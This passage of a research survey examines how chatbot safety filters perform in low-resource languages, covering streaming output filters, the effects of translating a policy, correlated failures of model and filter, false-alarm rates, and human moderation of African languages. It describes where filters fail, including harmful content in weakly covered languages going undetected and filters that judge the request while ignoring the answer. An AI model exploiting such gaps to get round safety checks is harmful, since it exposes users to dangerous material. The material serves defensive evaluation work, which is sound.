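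For Tibetan, alignment across languages may fail during tokenisation, before the model processes any meaning. XLM-R's tokeniser, for example, has almost no Tibetan vocabulary, so a codebook used with it could give harmful and harmless Tibetan requests similar scores. Adding harmful Tibetan requests to the codebook wouldn't help, because harmless ones would match them too.

*Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poor alignment can be corrected by removing the signal that marks an embedding as belonging to a particular language. It studied two models that match images to text, which were over 30 percentage points worse at finding the right match in low-resource languages. After the signal was removed from the final embeddings, a simple classifier could barely identify the language, but matching in low-resource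 languages changed by no more than 1.5 points. The differences had built up across the models' layers. Training that pulled translations together in the early layers improved matching by 10 and 17 points in the two models. Matching images to text is a different task from detecting harmful intent, but these results suggest that correcting the final embeddings is unlikely to be enough.

*Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages* (2026) describes a form of extra training that needs fewer resources. The method keeps the original sentences in the low-resource language and has a language model write similar and dissimilar sentences in English, because the model writes English better. More training data improved the results in most languages. The method still needs sentences in the low-resource language and a model that can read them.

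### Judging responses instead of requests

Alanova, Jiang, Verma, Balani and their colleagues all tested their methods on requests. An output filter could use the same mathematics, but it would need different examples. A codebook would have to contain harmful responses, and a safe answer on the same subject or a refusal that repeats the request might be very close to them. A detector like Jiang and colleagues' would need safe answers and refusals as its harmless examples, in every training language.

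Responses also tend to be longer. Suppose a response has nine harmless sentences, each with the embedding (1, 0), and one harmful sentence with the embedding (0, 1). The average of all ten embeddings is (0.9, 0.1), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the harmful sentence. The filter could check each sentence separately, but that creates more chances for false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 10% of harmless ten-sentence responses.

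*SEDATE* (2026) comes closer to checking the model's responses. It finds neurons (single units inside a model) that react to aggressive content in each language, and keeps those that the languages share. While the model is writing, SEDATE intervenes only if the model's internal activity starts to shift towards aggression. It changes the response rather than classifying it, and it targets only one kind of harm, so polite but dangerous instructions might not activate these neurons.

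## What an output filter does with a response in a minority language

An output filter checks the text the user is about to read. If a chatbot answers a Hausa question in English, the filter only has to handle English, and it can catch a harmful answer even if the input filter couldn't interpret the question. It can also catch harm that an input filter couldn't predict. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer, after several paragraphs, turns into instructions for making a chemical.

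A chatbot usually answers in the language of the question, so the output filter has to work in that language too. Responses are also harder to judge than requests. On WildGuardTest, an English test set with labels for both, HaloGuard's request filter has an F1 of 95.9, while its response filter has an F1 of 71.9 and misses 30% of the harmful responses.

### Judging a response while the model is writing it

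A filter that checks only the finished response can use the full text, but the user must either wait for the check or read the response before it has been checked. The main version of Qwen3Guard works on finished responses. An operator could run it repeatedly as the response grows, say every 32 tokens. A response of 320 tokens would then require ten checks, which process 32 + 64 + … + 320 = 1,760 tokens in total. Qwen3Guard's streaming version processes each of the 320 tokens once and labels it immediately.

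The streaming version flags a response only when two tokens in a row get a bad label, so that it doesn't react to one odd token. The Qwen Team had people mark the earliest harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the first flag fell within that sentence in 86% of them. By then the user may already have read part of the sentence. Lenin and colleagues advise operators to hold back a short stretch of text if they can't tolerate any leak of the most severe material. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the filter checks whole sentences while the text waits in a buffer. This requires software that can find the end of a sentence in every language, including Tibetan, which marks it with a vertical stroke instead of a full stop.

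A filter is somewhat less accurate when it checks a response as it streams, because it has to classify the response before it is complete. The table shows F1 on translated responses, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.

| Qwen3Guard | English, finished | English, streaming | Eight less prominent languages, finished | Eight less prominent languages, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 75.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 | 68.8 |
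| 4 billion | 79.3 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 74.6 |
| 8 billion | 78.4 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 74.3 |

The smallest model loses nothing in English but four points in the other languages.

The training method may add to the problem in low-resource languages. To find where harm begins in a training response, the Qwen Team cut the response off after each token and had several language models continue it. The team marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model judged the text so far to be unsafe. This works only if the models can write in the language and the guard that labels the continuations can judge text in it.

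### What the severity labels are for

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls text "unsafe" if it is harmful in most situations, "safe" if it is safe in most situations, and "controversial" if context determines whether it is harmful or people would disagree about that. With these labels, a service could deliver safe responses, block unsafe ones and send controversial ones for a second check. That check would also be useful in languages where the filter may label a response controversial only because it handles the language poorly.

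The choice between strict and loose mode matters much less for responses than for prompts, at least on the tests the Qwen Team used. On Arabic prompts, loose mode halved the largest model's F1. On Arabic responses, F1 is 77.2 in strict mode and 77.5 in loose mode. This may be partly because the tests contain different kinds of text. The Qwen Team also suggests that developers disagree more about prompts, because some let borderline prompts through, expecting the model to answer safely.

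### Filters that judge the question instead of the answer

An output filter loses its advantage if it bases its decision on the request. Lenin and colleagues found that an early version of their English filter did this. They tested it on 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same request, but one became harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The filter was right about both in only 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, a mistake it would sometimes have made if it had been judging the responses badly. It apparently ignored them and decided from the request.

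The cause was the training data. Almost 98% of the harmful responses in it were harmful from the first token, so the filter could score well without reading further. Lenin and colleagues wrote 106,043 more responses, with a safe and a harmful answer to each request, and trained a copy of the filter on them. They then averaged the two filters' weights. This raised the average F1 on six English tests from 72.8 to 83.6, but averaging also lost some of the benefit of the new training. In an earlier round, the corrected filter alone caught 73% of the responses that turned harmful partway through, while the averaged filter caught 48%.

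Their multilingual filter covers 17 languages and was trained mostly on PolyGuard's data, which doesn't record where in a response the harm begins. The training therefore treats every harmful response as harmful from the first token, which could encourage the same shortcut in languages other than English.

### Asylum questions in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai's *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* tested three filters on questions that asylum seekers might ask a chatbot. The researchers wrote 30 questions in English, translated them into Farsi and put all 60 to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. Farsi is Iran's national language but a minority language in the European countries where many of these questions arise.

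Each filter judged every response twice, once with a written policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi. The policy covered accuracy, privacy and discrimination as well as safety. A general filter would classify some of the risks as harmless. For example, a chatbot could endanger a political refugee by suggesting that they call the embassy of the country they fled.

One of the filters, FlowJudge, gave scores from 1 (harmful) to 5 (safe). A researcher who speaks Farsi scored the same responses by hand.

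| Model and language of the response | Researcher | FlowJudge, English policy | FlowJudge, Farsi policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.96 |
| Gemini, Farsi | 4.31 | 4.72 | 4.68 |
| GPT-4o, English | 3.93 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o, Farsi | 3.66 | 4.56 | 4.63 |
| Mistral, English | 4.10 | 4.20 | 4.86 |
| Mistral, Farsi | 3.55 | 4.65 | 4.82 |

The researcher thought all three models did worse in Farsi than in English. But with the English policy, FlowJudge rated GPT-4o and Mistral higher in Farsi, so an operator relying on it would have believed that Farsi speakers were getting better answers.

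Changing the language of the policy changed FlowJudge's score by two points or more in only 3 of 180 cases, but FlowJudge gave nearly everything a high score. Glider was much stricter, and its score changed by that much in 78 of 180 cases. The third filter used GPT-5-nano to judge whether a response followed the policy, and its verdict changed in about 15% of cases. It rejected 11 of Mistral's 30 English responses under the English policy and 3 under the Farsi one, while the researcher rejected none. Some of these changes may be random, since a language model can give different verdicts on the same text.

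The filters also produced made-up reasons, more often when the policy or the response was in Farsi. FlowJudge's criticism of one response was that it discouraged the user from seeking medical help, but the response did not do this. GPT-5-nano sometimes confused the user's question with the chatbot's answer, especially in Farsi. The early version of HaloGuard made a similar error.

This was a small test, with one human judge who was also an author, and the researchers ran FlowJudge and Glider only once. It is still good evidence that translating a policy can change a filter's verdicts. An operator can easily check for this by running the same responses through the filter with the original policy and then with the translated one.

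### When the model and the filter fail together

Operators often treat two layers of protection as if their failure rates multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model answers 30% of harmful requests in some language, and that the output filter misses 40% of harmful responses. If the failures are independent, 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the requests end in a harmful answer on the user's screen. The correct formula is

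share delivered = P(model answers) × P(filter misses, given that the model answered).

The second factor can be anything from 0 to 1. If the responses that the model fails to withhold are exactly the ones the filter can't judge, all 30% get through.

A less extreme case is more likely. Suppose half the requests are in the standard form of a language and half are in a dialect. In the standard form, the model answers 10% of the harmful requests and the filter misses 10% of the harmful responses. In the dialect, the model answers 50% and the filter misses 70%. The averages are still 30% and 40%, but the share that gets through is half of 1% plus half of 35%, or 18%. Multiplying the averages would give only 12%. The two layers' failures are independent within each half, but they overlap across the full set of requests because both layers are weak in the dialect.

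Some overlap seems likely in practice because developers often build chatbots and filters from similar language models, with the same gaps in their data. An output filter that bases its decision on the request is also likely to fail on the same requests as an input filter. But the overlap could be small in some languages. For example, a model that can't write Twi may drift into French, which the filter handles well. Measuring the overlap requires running both layers on the same requests, and Lenin and colleagues list a joint test of their two filters as future work.

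### What to do with a response the filter cannot judge

A classifier gives a score to any text, even one it can't process, so the operator can't tell from the score alone when the verdict is a guess. That takes a separate criterion, such as a list of languages in which native speakers have tested the filter. A language identifier can then pick out responses in all other languages. The operator has five main options for those responses.

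If the filter lets the response through, the user's only protection is the model's own refusals. This may be acceptable for a chatbot that answers questions about train times, but not for one that discusses medicines.

Blocking every response in a minority language prevents harm but also cuts off everyone who uses that language, and nearly all of them have asked for something harmless. They may go to a service with fewer safeguards. According to *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, refugees already take sensitive questions to general chatbots because they hesitate to ask humanitarian ones that have guardrails.

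The service can also translate the response into English and check the translation. This carries the usual risk of a bad translation. The filter also checks a text the user never reads, so it may miss a harmful mistake in the original that doesn't appear in the translation.

A chatbot could avoid this problem by answering a Tigrinya question in English or Amharic, because the filter and the user would then receive the same text. But some users won't be able to read the answer, and others may resent a service that accepts questions in their language and replies in the majority language. If the service translates the approved answer back into Tigrinya, any translation error reaches the user unchecked.

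The remaining option is to send the response to a person who knows the language. This is the most reliable choice if such a person is available, but a user in a live conversation won't wait an hour for a reply.

An operator can combine these options according to the subject. If the identifier and a rough translation suggest a question about cooking, the service might deliver the response. If they suggest self-harm, it might withhold the response and show a crisis line's number in a message that a native speaker wrote beforehand in the user's language.

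### A hundred harmful responses among 100,000

Harmful responses are rare in ordinary use, so most of the responses that even a fairly accurate filter flags will be harmless. Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 responses in some language and 100 of them are harmful. A filter with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 60 harmful responses and 4,995 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Delivered | Total |
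|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 60 of the 5,055 flagged responses, or one in 84, are harmful. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need 84 hours to check them all. The reviewer still wouldn't see the other 40 harmful responses, because the filter didn't flag them.

A second filter could reduce the number of harmless responses the service blocks. Suppose the service translates the flagged responses and checks them again, and this check flags 80% of the harmful ones but only 10% of the harmless ones. The service then blocks 48 harmful responses and about 500 harmless ones. It lets through another 12 harmful responses, but it also lets through nearly 4,500 harmless ones that the first filter had flagged. If the two filters make the same mistakes, the improvement will be smaller.

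Large platforms have to keep false alarms far below 5%. According to Capital FM's *TikTok removes 750,000 videos in Kenya over content violations* (2026), TikTok removed 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos published in the second quarter of 2026, and automated systems made 97.4% of the removals. Even if every removal had been a mistake, the false-positive rate would be only about 0.4%. At 5%, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 2.1 billion videos. It reinstated about 6.3 million of the removed videos (3.3%) after appeals, but the share of mistakes could be higher, since not everyone appeals.

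### What a separate threshold can fix

HaloGuard's multilingual filter flags a response in every language when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675. On translated test responses, it missed 4.6% of the harmful ones in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Each language had about 284 harmful responses, so it missed roughly 13 in English and 63 in Hindi, a difference too large to be due to chance. The true error rates may be higher, because the developers based some of the training data on the filter's mistakes in this same test.

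A lower threshold for Hindi would reduce the misses but flag more harmless responses, and the filter already flags 12.8% of the harmless responses in Hindi, compared with 4.7% in English. A separate threshold therefore can't bring both error rates in Hindi down to the English level. If 100 out of 100,000 responses in each language were harmful, the filter would wrongly block about 12,800 in Hindi and 4,700 in English. The real numbers should be lower, because ordinary conversations are probably easier to judge than test cases.

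Whether the operator should equalise missed harm or wrongly blocked text across languages depends on the service. Mukherjee and Mathew (2026), in *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, suggest comparing languages on F1, how often a filter flags safe content, and whether users have the same chance of a fair review when they appeal. Equal F1 is the weakest of these targets because F1 doesn't separate missed harm from false alarms. Mukherjee and Mathew also warn that persistent wrongful removals can silence a language community. This would be hard to notice in the error rates, because the filter has fewer messages to get wrong if people stop writing in the language.

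### Human reviewers who don't speak the language

Human review helps only if the reviewer can read the response. Chamisa (2026) retells a March 2026 Christian Science Monitor report on Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker who moderated videos for TikTok in Kenya. His queue included videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and he took it down if many people had.

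So the decision often depended on users' reports, which are a poor substitute for understanding the content. A hostile group can report a harmless video many times, and a harmful video may go unreported because it circulates among people who like it. Reports would be even less reliable for a chatbot, because the only person who reads a response may be the one who wanted it.

Speaking a related language isn't always enough to judge a post. CDT (2024), a research and advocacy group, found that moderators who handle posts from across the Arab world often don't understand the North African dialects they judge, and that their decisions are inconsistent. KICTANet's *Content Moderation of Kiswahili on Social Media Platforms* describes how three platforms moderate Swahili. Meta applied the same policies everywhere. TikTok tried to take account of local culture but relied mainly on Kenyans, although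 people also speak Swahili in Tanzania, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. JamiiForums employed native moderators from each country, which gave it a better understanding of context. A chatbot company could hire native moderators for a few languages, but doing so for a hundred would be expensive.

According to testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators*, employers could cut moderators' pay for missing performance targets, even when the material was complex and unclear. That pressure gives moderators a reason to guess quickly. The Standard's *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* reports that more than 100 former moderators are seeking redress from Meta and its contractor Sama over low pay and psychological harm.

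TikTok has been cutting its human teams. LBC's *TikTok whistleblower warns AI moderation risks a 'generation’s mental health'* reports 400 job losses in London and 300 in Ireland, and a plan to lay off all 250 moderators in Nashville. These figures don't show how many reviewers TikTok has for any African language. Chamisa reports that the company declined to say which African languages its automated tools cover.

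All this evidence comes from social media. A chatbot company has fewer public complaints to guide it. Its reviewers would also be reading private conversations, so users would need to know that this could happen.

### Which languages to improve first

No company can afford native reviewers and thousands of test cases in every language at once. Mukherjee and Mathew say that most platforms invest where most of their users are. There is a reasonable case for this, since an improvement in a large language reaches more people, the company can measure the result, and labelled examples are easier to find. User numbers are also harder to dispute than estimates of danger.

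Mukherjee and Mathew propose to direct spending by risk instead:

R = f(vulnerability, service impact).

Vulnerability covers conflict, social instability and the number of young users. Service impact covers how much people depend on the service and how badly it currently works for them. The function f is not specified, so the formula is more a list of things to consider than something a company could calculate.

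An invented example shows where the two approaches lead to different choices. Language A has 50 million users and 50,000 harmful responses a month, and language B has 1 million users and 1,000 harmful responses. For the same money, the company can reduce the miss rate from 5% to 4% in A or from 60% to 30% in B. The first option would stop 500 more harmful responses a month, and the second would stop 300. A has 50 times as many users, but spending the money there stops less than twice as many harmful responses. If a harmful response in B is twice as likely to get somebody hurt, because the country where B is spoken is at war, the company should put B first.

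The Star's *Online threats in Ethiopia reveal content moderation failures* (2025) describes a 32-year-old feminist who fled to Kenya after people on TikTok called for her murder. She said that the company "abysmally fails" to moderate Amharic, Tigrinya and Afaan Oromoo. Amharic is one of only four African languages that language models handle with any consistency, according to a 2025 study that Chamisa cites, so speakers of most other African languages probably have less protection.

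Directing money by risk is difficult because companies know least about the languages where the risk may be greatest. Chala (2026), who studied hate-speech detection in Amharic and Afan Oromo, notes that most evidence on AI moderation comes from Western languages. A company that has never measured its miss rate in Tigrinya can't calculate how much an improvement would achieve. It would first have to pay for a small test written by native speakers. Mukherjee and Mathew also recommend baseline assessments of this kind.

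User numbers are low in some languages partly because the service works badly in them, so a company that divides its budget by user numbers will keep neglecting those languages. User numbers also don't account for people who deliberately choose a weakly protected language and who may do harm in a country where nobody speaks it. For the most dangerous material, such as help with weapons, this is a strong reason to set a minimum standard for every language the chatbot can write, and to divide only the rest of the budget by users or by risk.
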